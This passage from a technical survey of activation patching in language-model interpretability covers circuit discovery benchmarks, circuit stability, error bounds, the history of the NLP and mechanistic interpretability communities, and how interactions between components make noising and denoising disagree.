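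"Sparse Feature Circuits" used integrated gradients to estimate the indirect effect of each node, which was either a sparse autoencoder feature or the autoencoder's reconstruction error. It kept the nodes above one threshold, then the edges above another. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. The comparison somewhat favours features, because a single error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged performance.

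Small circuits were also easier to read. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues found features that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, others that detect the start of the clause that modifies it, and others that promote a matching verb. To keep the circuit small enough to label by hand, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained. That circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour.

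Features also had a practical use. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They inspected its circuit and removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to the job. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after retraining. The procedure required no training examples that separated gender from profession.

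Later work challenged the claim that small circuits require features. Marks and colleagues had used "neuron" for any single number in a component's output vector. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead tested the neurons inside MLP layers, which made circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama-3.1-8B on the same kind of agreement task. When they also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, the relevance-based variant of attribution patching, the remaining gap between neurons and features closed, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Features had appeared to give smaller circuits because of which numbers were called neurons and how they were scored. Features may still be easier to interpret. People who rated both for Marks and colleagues found them so, but they were rating neurons as that earlier study defined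 them.

### A common benchmark

Researchers had usually tested new methods on their own choice of tasks, metrics and circuit sizes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods under the same conditions. Its circuit track covers four tasks: identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, answering simple multiple-choice questions and answering school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

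The benchmark measures each method's faithfulness at ten circuit sizes instead of one threshold, ranging from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. It then draws a curve through the results. One score is the area under this curve, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave like the model. A faithfulness of 1.3 improves the first score but worsens the second. Some earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for both task performance and similarity to the model, without distinguishing them.

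These are some of the results for the second score, where 0 is best:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Indirect object, Llama-3.1-8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
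| Attribution patching of components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues found EAP-IG the best method overall, but its margin over EAP on this score was small. Across the eleven combinations of model and task, the averages work out at about 0.07 for EAP-IG and 0.08 for EAP. Methods that rank whole components did much worse, partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges.

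Surprisingly, exact patching did far worse on Qwen than EAP and EAP-IG, which are meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues also tested a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. There, exact patching identified the right edges less well than a random ranking, with an area under the curve of 0.28 against 0.44, while one version of EAP-IG reached 0.81. Exact patching is slow, so they had run it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the result. They also pointed out that an edge's effect on its own may not predict what happens when many edges change together, as happens in any test of a circuit. But a method that learns which edges to keep by altering many at once did not come first either, so interactions between edges are probably not the whole explanation.

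*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective strategies in a competition based on the benchmark combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. Arora and colleagues have since found that RelP performs best among the attribution methods on the benchmark.

### How much discovered circuits vary

The benchmark compares methods by how well their circuits perform, but it doesn't test whether a method would find the same circuit again. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and measures how much that estimate varies.

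Even with exact patching, which has no approximation error, an edge's effect in GPT-2 small varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates these effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this variation, but edges near the cut-off can still move in or out of the circuit.

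Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from their original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared circuits by dividing the number of shared edges by the number of distinct edges in the two circuits combined. The average across three tasks and three models was 0.561, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. Circuits from paraphrased prompts were more alike, averaging 0.799, but that average excludes subject-verb agreement, which had no paraphrases. Circuits were more consistent in GPT-2 small than in two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, so results from GPT-2 small, the most studied model, may overstate how stable the methods are on other models.

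The choice of settings made a larger difference. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, varying the scoring method, the replacement value and the way they combined scores across prompts. On Greater-Than, six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so a researcher could hardly have told them apart by performance alone. Yet one of these six had an overlap of 0.086 with the most central of the seven circuits. On the indirect object task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, but this instability is less troubling because all of the circuits for that task performed poorly, disagreeing with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

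Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much a circuit changes under resampling, and tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling it stable. Their own average was only 0.561. The measure counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a stable core could still score low if its less important edges keep changing. Unstable estimates also don't prove that a model has several equally valid circuits, since some of the variation may come from small samples or inaccurate gradients.

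### Bounds on the error

Resampling shows how much a circuit varies in practice, while a mathematical bound limits how wrong a score can be. Zhang and Wang derived such bounds for attribution patching. After their second-order correction, the remaining error for one component is at most:

L‖δ‖³ ÷ 6

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the patch and L limits how quickly the curvature can change along it. Splitting the patch into K steps divides the bound by K², so five steps make it 25 times smaller.

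The bound is proven, but applying it requires knowing L, which Zhang and Wang estimated from the curvature at three points along each patch. With these estimates, the bound held for 82% of the component and prompt pairs they checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. In the remaining cases, the curvature presumably changed faster somewhere between the three points.

Zhang and Wang also derived a bound for the procedure that corrects only the components with unreliable scores, but it covers the sum of the components' separate effects. A faithfulness test replaces everything outside the circuit at once, so its result also depends on how each pair of components interacts. An accurate score for every component therefore doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit. The number of calculations needed to measure all of these interactions grows with the square of the number of components. Formal research on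 provable robustness, which Zhang and Wang cite as a separate line of work, aims for a different kind of guarantee. To certify a whole circuit, a proof would have to cover the joint replacement for every input in a stated range, whereas a faithfulness score covers only the tested prompts.

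## How the method spread between research communities

The methods described so far came from two research communities that had little contact until about 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe traced the history of both communities.

The older community formed within natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Its members began publishing detailed analyses of neural language models around 2016 and held the first BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpretability, in 2018. By 2020, NLP's main conference had a separate track for such work. Geiger, Richardson and Potts presented their first interchange interventions at BlackboxNLP that year.

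The newer community called its work mechanistic interpretability. It began at OpenAI with image classifiers, and some of its founders later moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Many who joined came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because they believed language models posed an existential risk that better understanding could reduce. Until mid-2023, the community shared most of its results on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the wider AI safety community opposed formal publication because they feared it would advance dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know this work existed. Newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often learned from guides whose earliest readings on language models were from 2021 or 2022, so the guides left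 out the first papers on patching.

Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older field, and they sorted authors into communities by background and professional network rather than by method. Their history therefore reflects one side's view, but the spread of activation patching supports it well.

### Credit for the technique

In a popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability, Nanda listed activation patching as a mechanistic technique and attributed it to Meng et al.'s ROME paper. He classified ROME itself as non-mechanistic, although its developers had used patching to decide where to edit the model. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this as a sign that "mechanistic" had come to describe a group of people more than a kind of method. They also point out that Vig et al. and Geiger et al. had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020, two years before ROME.

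The mistake is understandable because Meng and colleagues had given the method a memorable name, causal tracing, which Nanda still used as a synonym for activation patching in his post on attribution patching. But Meng and colleagues had also acknowledged that they built on work by Vig and colleagues, so readers could have found the earlier work through that citation.

Nanda's later papers give a fuller history. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda described activation patching as a variant of causal mediation analysis, cited both 2020 papers, and credited Meng and colleagues only with the version that adds noise. Other researchers still differ on which papers they cite for the method. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, from October 2026, cites only Meng and colleagues as the source of activation patching. *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, from September 2026, cites seven papers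 and lists Vig and colleagues first.

Which paper a writer cites affects which ideas readers learn along with the method. Vig and colleagues use it for mediation analysis, Geiger and colleagues use it to test whether a model implements a stated algorithm, and the ROME paper uses it to search for stored facts.

### One name for several operations

The names caused confusion too. *Causal Abstraction*, the general theory developed by Geiger and others, compares how researchers use the term "activation patching". It reports that Wang and colleagues meant interchange interventions, while Conmy and colleagues, Zhang and Nanda, and Heimersheim and Nanda also included ablations, which can replace an activation with zero or an average. It proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) instead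 used "activation patching" as a collective term for all these operations and for replacing activations with random noise.

Definitions could shift even within one author's work. Nanda intended *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer* as a standard reference for the field's vocabulary, but a reader commented that its entries for activation patching, causal tracing and resample ablation no longer matched the definitions in Nanda's post on attribution patching.

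The terms also changed meaning as they moved into other fields. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) defines causal tracing as patching one layer and measuring how activations in later layers change. Meng and colleagues had measured the change in the model's answer. A patch can alter many later activations without changing the answer, so the two procedures can lead to different conclusions about the same site.

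Steering is a separate technique that uses similar code. To steer a model, a researcher usually adds a chosen vector to its activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more polite. Patching instead reuses a value from another run to measure what that value contributes. However, *Causal Abstraction* notes that some researchers use "activation patching" for arbitrary transformations of an activation, which are closer to steering. It seems best to leave steering out of an estimate of how widely researchers use patching, because changing a model's behaviour with a vector does not show that the model normally uses that vector.

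### People and laboratories

Co-authorship is the clearest record of how patching moved between groups. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, co-authored both Vig and colleagues' study of gender bias, which was part of the original NLP work, and Meng and colleagues' study of facts, through which many mechanistic researchers learned of the method. In 2023 he complained publicly that a new paper on interpreting and controlling language models had ignored about five years of earlier research. A year later, he co-authored *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which combined patching with the sparse autoencoders that Anthropic had helped to popularize.

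Arthur Conmy contributed to several stages in the development of circuit discovery. He worked on the indirect object circuit at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organization, then led the work on ACDC and co-authored the paper on edge attribution patching.

Nanda did more than anyone else to explain the method to newcomers. He had worked with Chris Olah at Anthropic, and by February 2023, when he appeared on the podcast AXRP (2023), he was doing independent research and writing introductory resources. That June he posted *How to think about activation patching* on the AI Alignment Forum. He then co-authored the two main guides to good practice, one with Zhang and one with Heimersheim, and the paper on AtP*. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a similar move from forum posts to research papers more widely, as mechanistic researchers began to publish at academic conferences.

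By then the two communities were also writing papers together. In 2024, Geiger and Nanda co-authored a paper on misleading results from patching parts of an activation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) had authors from companies, nonprofits and universities, including Nanda, Conmy, Geiger and David Bau, who had co-authored the ROME paper. Among its authors, Conmy had moved to Google DeepMind, and Goldowsky-Dill, who had developed path patching at Redwood, had moved to Apollo Research, another AI safety organization. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the communities also merged because "mechanistic" work attracted students and grants, which gave NLP researchers an incentive to adopt the label.

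Co-authorship shows that researchers had the opportunity to pass the method on, but not that they did. The laboratories' own papers are better evidence of use:

- **Redwood Research** produced the indirect object circuit, causal scrubbing and path patching in 2022 and 2023.
- **Google DeepMind** researchers used patching to study how models compensate for damage. In that paper, McGrath and colleagues took causal tracing from Meng and colleagues and resample ablation from Redwood's causal scrubbing team, so they drew on both lines of work. Kramár and colleagues, who developed AtP* in 2024, all worked there too.
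- **Anthropic** was the site of Nanda's attribution patching project in early 2022. He finished the write-up in his own time after leaving, and it appeared a year later.

The Anthropic project suggests that published papers can lag behind what companies do internally, or omit it. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how often these organizations use patching in late 2026.

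More recently, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which partially trace the steps from a prompt to a model's response. They treat each graph as a set of hypotheses and test it by perturbing the model, for instance by suppressing a feature to see whether the response changes. These tests share the causal logic of patching, but many copy nothing from a second run. They are therefore evidence that Anthropic uses causal interventions, but not that it uses activation patching specifically.

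### Software and courses

Software libraries let researchers patch a model without writing custom code for each experiment. Anthropic had an internal tool, Garcon, for inspecting and editing activations. After leaving the company, Nanda found the public alternatives so frustrating that he built TransformerLens, an open-source library whose main features imitate Garcon's. It can now load more than 9,000 models and lets users store or replace any activation as the model runs. Conmy and colleagues used it for ACDC. Universities also built their own tools. Stanford's NLP group produced pyvene, and *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) introduced a library from a group led by Northeastern University and a service that runs users' experiments on shared copies of very large models. The Northeastern-led team included Bau, as well as Marks and Mueller, who also worked on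 feature circuits.

Courses then taught the method through its best-known examples. In ARENA, a set of online tutorials by Callum McDougall, students learn activation patching and path patching by replicating the indirect object study. McDougall later joined the Anthropic team that developed attribution graphs. At Northeastern, Bau Lab's *Week 5* introduces patching as "the fundamental intervention method", with the ROME paper as the first required reading. In class, students use causal tracing to look for where a model processes puns, and for their projects they have to patch a model to find where it computes a concept of their choice. The course notes describe adding noise to every token of the prompt, whereas Meng and colleagues added it only to the subject. The course also teaches that facts are in MLP layers, but that week's notes don't mention how much the evidence depends on the choice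 of noise and metric.

Patching has reached textbooks for students who do not specialize in interpretability. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) wrote *Agentic Large Language Models* for a graduate course on AI agents and gave patching its own section. They contrast it with tools that only find correlations, and write that it allows researchers to make "definitive causal claims". This is too strong unless qualified, because a result may hold only for the prompts and metric tested.

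### New subjects

In the last two years, researchers have applied patching to much more than the short English sentences it was developed on. Each new subject needs its own version of a matched pair.

*MechIR* (2025) adapts the method to search engines. One input is a document with a word from the user's query added at the end, and the other is the same document with padding of equal length added instead. The metric is the model's relevance score for the document, so patching can show which components respond to the extra word.

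Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, studied what language models do when a program's comments or names contradict its code. They wrote 45 sets of short Python programs. One version of a program, for example, has the word "odd" in its description although the code still handles even numbers. All four models they tested often followed the misleading description. The researchers then patched the residual stream between matched versions, at every layer and token. The important states were at the changed words in early layers, at a few intermediate tokens in middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in late layers. The intermediate tokens are the informative part of this result, because much of the rest follows from the design: the two versions differ only at the changed words, and the model has to answer at the end of the prompt. Abdelsalam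 and colleagues describe their study as among the first to apply such causal methods in software engineering.

*Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025) investigated why some models that combine text and images agree with obviously false statements about a picture. In LLaVA-1.5, patching in activations from a run where the model had correctly rejected a false statement fixed the wrong answer in about 23% of cases. Thube reported the largest effects in the model's middle and late cross-attention layers, but LLaVA-1.5 has no separate cross-attention layers for combining image and text. It feeds both into the same attention layers, so it is unclear which part of the model the finding refers to.

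The robot study tested two models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, that turn language and camera images into movements. It used five kinds of altered instruction, from a synonym to no instruction at all. Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions, such as "right" instead of "left", and much less to more abstract wording. The effects were concentrated in different layers in the two models. Attribution patching agreed closely with exact patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5.

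### Measuring adoption

Many researchers call patching standard, but there is no good measure of how many use it. The available counts all measure something else.

Publication databases track mechanistic interpretability as a field rather than activation patching itself, and they track the field poorly. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. The growth is probably real, but the totals are far too low. They explain that such searches miss blog posts and papers that do not use the phrase, while broader searches return unrelated work on mechanisms in medicine and engineering. A search for "activation patching" would have a similar problem, because much of the relevant work uses other names for it. Citation counts for the founding papers would not solve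 this either, since many people cite the ROME paper for its editing method.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers from an existing review and recorded which models the papers studied, but not which methods they used. They found that about 61% of the papers published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Classifying the same papers by type of intervention could give a first estimate of how common patching was up to 2024.

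Downloads are another possible measure. NNsight gets 6,807 downloads a week and pyvene gets 1,004, according to DepScope, a site that collects data on software packages. These are not counts of users. *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, a guide for Python developers, calls such counts "highly inaccurate" because stored copies lower them and automated scripts can inflate them. The libraries also have uses other than activation patching. The description of pyvene on ecosyste.ms lists model editing, steering and robustness as well as interpretability. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate NNsight with an example that sets three neurons to a fixed value, rather than to activations from another run, so that the model outputs the opposite of what it otherwise would.

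The claim that patching is standard therefore rests mainly on researchers' descriptions of their own field. Thube calls it a standard tool, Abdelsalam and colleagues say the same of causal tracing and patching in language models, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call it the main technique of its kind. Most of these judgements come from people who had chosen to use or review the method, and the judgements are not independent because these people tend to cite the same few papers. The courses and the studies of code and robots are somewhat better evidence, because they teach or apply patching as an established method and most of their authors had no part in developing it.

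## What patching assumes about separable components

Researchers who all use activation patching may still disagree about how networks are organized, because the technique itself commits them to very little. The commitments come from what they do with the results. A typical study runs patches, ranks components by their scores, and then presents the top-ranked components as the mechanism behind a behaviour. The assumptions get stronger at each step:

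| What the researcher does | What has to be true of the network |
|---|---|
| Runs a patch | It computes its output in steps, and the researcher can overwrite the intermediate values |
| Ranks components by their scores | The components' effects roughly add up |
| Calls the top-ranked components the mechanism | A few components carry most of the effect, the chosen units suit the computation, and no important backups are hidden |

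Activation patching can be run on any neural network, because it only requires replacing an intermediate value and recomputing whatever depends on it. The result correctly describes the effect of that replacement, even in a network where every component depends on every other.

If a ranking gives three components scores of 3, 2 and 1, a reader will expect the first to matter most and the first two together to be worth about 5. Both expectations are safe only if each component contributes the same amount whatever the others are doing. Heimersheim and Nanda state this assumption openly, writing that most patching effects are "linear and additive in logit space". In their example, a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the other name, whatever the rest of the model has contributed. They acknowledge that additivity fails when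 a component's output depends on the current logit difference, but find that the assumption works well in practice.

Calling the top-ranked set of components the mechanism is an additional claim, and not everyone who ranks components makes it. Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically test whether a circuit is sufficient and do not claim to have found the smallest one.

### AND and OR

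The smallest networks in which effects fail to add have two components, A and B, that feed an output. Heimersheim and Nanda use two such cases to explain why noising and denoising can disagree. Suppose that A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. A researcher patches A alone:

| Output | Effect of denoising A | Effect of noising A |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 (output rises from 0 to 1) | 0 (output stays at 1) |
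| A AND B | 0 (output stays at 0) | 1 (output falls from 1 to 0) |
| A + B | 1 (output rises from 0 to 1) | 1 (output falls from 2 to 1) |

With OR, noising A does nothing because B is still clean and is enough by itself. With AND, denoising A does nothing because B is still corrupted. The same holds for B, so a researcher who only noises will miss both inputs of an OR, and one who only denoises will miss both inputs of an AND. The direction of patching doesn't matter when the components simply add.

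Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words as necessary. Denoising one site at a time identifies only the neuron, because restoring either word without the other doesn't help. Restoring the neuron works because its clean value already reflects both words.

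In real models, a head that depends on an earlier head resembles an AND gate, and a head with a backup resembles an OR gate. Backups are usually imperfect, so noising a head that has one usually still shows some effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% for how much of a lost contribution other components make up, so noising a component that contributes 10 would still show an effect of about 3.

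In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned these cases into a method for sorting connections. They found one circuit by noising and another of the same size by denoising. They labeled connections that appeared only in the noising circuit AND, those that appeared only in the denoising circuit OR, and those that appeared in both ADDER. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, removing one OR connection did little damage, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one.

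Circuits built from both directions were more complete than circuits of the same size found by noising alone, in that removing them hurt the model's performance on the task more. The two kinds were about equally faithful, so a faithfulness score would not have shown that the noising-only circuits were missing OR connections.

Chen and colleagues found that ADDER connections contributed far more to the output than the other two types, which supports the belief that effects mostly add. But the share of each type depended on the search method. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of all three, while a method that learns which connections to keep found many more ADDERs. The labels also depend on cut-offs. If the cut-off is 0.05, a connection with a noising effect of 0.06 and a denoising effect of 0.04 counts as AND, although it is close to additive. The shares therefore don't yet reliably measure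 how additive a network is.

### The interaction formula

Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace the two logical cases with a formula that applies to any component. It uses four runs. Write Y(rest, component) for the output metric, where the first entry gives the state of the rest of the network and the second gives the state of the patched component:

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

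denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

The interaction effect is the first quantity minus the second:

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

They call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, so:

noising effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

For A OR B, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the noising effect is 1 + (−1) = 0. For A AND B, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the noising effect is 0 + 1 = 1. For A + B, the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A negative interaction means the component matters less when the rest of the network is in its clean state, and a positive one means it matters more.

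The formula holds by definition, so experiments cannot refute it, but they can show how large the interaction is. A denoising effect is "pure" only in the sense that it leaves out the interaction. It still measures the component in one particular setting, a network processing the corrupted prompt. Neither denoising nor noising gives the importance of a component in isolation.

The same four runs divide up the whole gap between the clean and corrupted outputs:

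total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction

The pure direct effect is the change in output when everything except the component becomes clean. For OR, the pure direct effect, pure indirect effect and interaction sum to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For AND, they sum to 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, so the entire effect is interaction, as it was for Pearl's patient who needed both the drug and aspirin.

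Authors use "natural indirect effect" for different quantities. Pearl defined it with the treatment held at its reference value. Vig and colleagues used the same definition, with the original prompt as the reference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the corrupted prompt as the reference, which makes Pearl's quantity the denoising effect. They call this the pure indirect effect, following an older convention, and reserve "natural indirect effect" for noising. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses "natural" for both and distinguishes a "pure" version from a "total" one. "Noising effect" and "denoising effect" are safer names because they specify which run receives the patch.

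### A bypass around every component

Interactions can arise anywhere in a transformer because information in the residual stream can travel around any component as well as through it. For an attention head, the paths around it include the other heads in its layer. A patch changes what the component adds to the residual stream, but the information that bypasses it keeps its values from the run that receives the patch. Later layers transform the sum of the two nonlinearly, so the patch's effect can depend on those values.

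Suppose that a component's output is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, that the bypass goes from 0 to 2, and that the later layers square the sum. The clean output is (2 + 1)² = 9 and the corrupted output is 0. Denoising the component raises the output from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. Noising it lowers the output from 9 to 4, an effect of 5. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 4, even though the component's own output changes by 1 in both experiments. If the later layers doubled the sum, both effects would be 2 and the interaction would be 0.

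Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved a general version of this result for smooth networks:

interaction = δ_M · H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two runs, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and H̄ is the average curvature (Hessian) of the later computation over the region the four runs span. In the example, the interaction is 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. The interaction is therefore small if the component barely changes, if the bypass barely changes, or if the later layers are nearly linear over that region.

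Curvature also causes the errors in attribution patching, but there the main error term is quadratic in the component's own change and does not involve the bypass. If the component changes only a little and the rest of the stream changes a lot, a gradient can accurately predict the effect of the patch even though the interaction between them is large. Accurate estimates of patching effects are therefore not evidence that the effects are additive.

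### When noising and denoising disagree

If interactions were negligible, noising and denoising would rank components in the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings across all attention heads, using exact patching and a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated:

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
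| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Agreement was best when the clean and corrupted prompts were most alike, as the formula predicts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this to explain why Vig and colleagues found in 2020 that attention heads were nearly additive. The prompts in that 2020 experiment differed only in a pronoun.

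The low correlations may overstate the practical problem. Many heads have effects close to zero, so small differences can reorder them without changing which heads a researcher would keep. But the most important heads moved too. These are some of the results for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with each head's rank out of 144 in brackets:

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
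|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1st) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12th) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2nd) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142nd) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4th) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20th) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1st) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19th) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2nd) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144th) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144th) |

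Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect in the model, but its noising effect is about a ninth as large. Head 9.6, which also copies the right name, looks harmful under noising. Wang and colleagues had found large effects for both heads with path patching, which prevents later heads from compensating.

Denoising has the opposite weakness. Restoring the heads that detect the repeated name, or the S-inhibition heads that use this information, has almost no measured effect. The corrupted prompts contain three new names, so the name movers can't copy "Mary" from them even when the signal for which position to avoid is restored.

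The damage from these errors depends on how many heads the researcher keeps. Noising lowered the ranks of the four backups that most resemble name movers, but three of them stayed in the top 26, the size of the published circuit. Denoising dropped eight of the nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads from the top 26. The denoising effect also varied so much across prompts that its standard deviation was larger than its average for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads.

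When the prompts are made more alike by swapping names, the two patching directions agree well, but noising then ranks none of the four induction heads, including head 5.5, in the top 26. These heads contribute almost entirely through interactions, so an experiment that suppresses interactions also misses them.

Interactions are much rarer in the artificial models that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. Tracr compiles a written program into a transformer that stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 Tracr programs from a public benchmark and found that the interaction was negligible for every component and input pair in 99 of them. Because such models rarely test how a method handles interactions, a good score on them is little evidence that the method will handle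 interactions well in a trained language model.

### Patching several components together

Rankings usually lead to experiments on sets of components, and here a second kind of interaction appears. For two components:

joint noising effect = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

The signs are the reverse of the earlier ones. For A OR B, noising each component alone has no effect and noising both has an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. For A AND B, the separate effects add up to 2 and the joint effect is 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. Larger sets of components have an interaction term for every pair, every triple and so on.

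Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an example by treating the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit as one group and the other 118 heads as another. Patching corrupted values into the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but doing the same to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The result held on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted, because they then pushed the model towards the wrong name. How much these heads matter therefore depends on whether the circuit is intact.

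A separate study of the same circuit, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removed the three name movers and their eight backups together. The joint effect was 1.30, while the eleven separate effects added up to 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was roughly the sum of the separate ones. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined ten heads from the task and found that three of them, including name movers 9.9 and 10.0, showed almost no effect when patched singly but contributed substantially in pairs. Additivity may therefore describe most heads in this model well and still fail for the heads that researchers most want to explain.

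The failure was milder in the Greater-Than task, where Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed two early MLP layers from GPT-2 small. Removing one layer alone lowered the metric by 0.374, and removing the other alone lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, so the separate effects, which sum to 0.891, captured about 80% of the joint effect, compared with about half for the name movers and their backups.

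Evidence from outside language models is harder to interpret. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed features three at a time from a model trained on cell data. Of the 5,000 joint effects measured, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects, 5.8% were about equal to it and 0.14% were larger. The paper attributes this to redundancy and concludes that the model has no gates that need several features at once. But removing both inputs of an AND gate does no more than removing one, so a network full of AND gates would also produce joint effects smaller than the sum. The features in each set also came from the same biological pathway, which makes overlap more likely. The result is good evidence against additivity in these sets, but it does not show what kind of dependence causes the shortfall.

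### From a ranking to a mechanism

Even when components don't interact, the top-ranked ones form the mechanism only if the effect is concentrated in them. If a thousand components contribute equally, the top 26 are not a mechanism in any useful sense, however accurately researchers measured them. Researchers can test for concentration by measuring a circuit's faithfulness at different sizes, but hidden backups and unsuitable units are harder to detect.

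*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) relates backups to a long-standing problem in the philosophy of causation. Suppose two children throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment, a case philosophers call overdetermination. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one cause at a time would suggest that neither rock broke it. In a related case, preemption, the first rock arrives sooner, and the second would have broken the bottle only if the first had missed. Backup heads resemble this second rock. Preemption is easier to discover because a researcher can remove the components already found and look for new ones that take over, whereas overdetermination leaves the researcher with no first component to remove.

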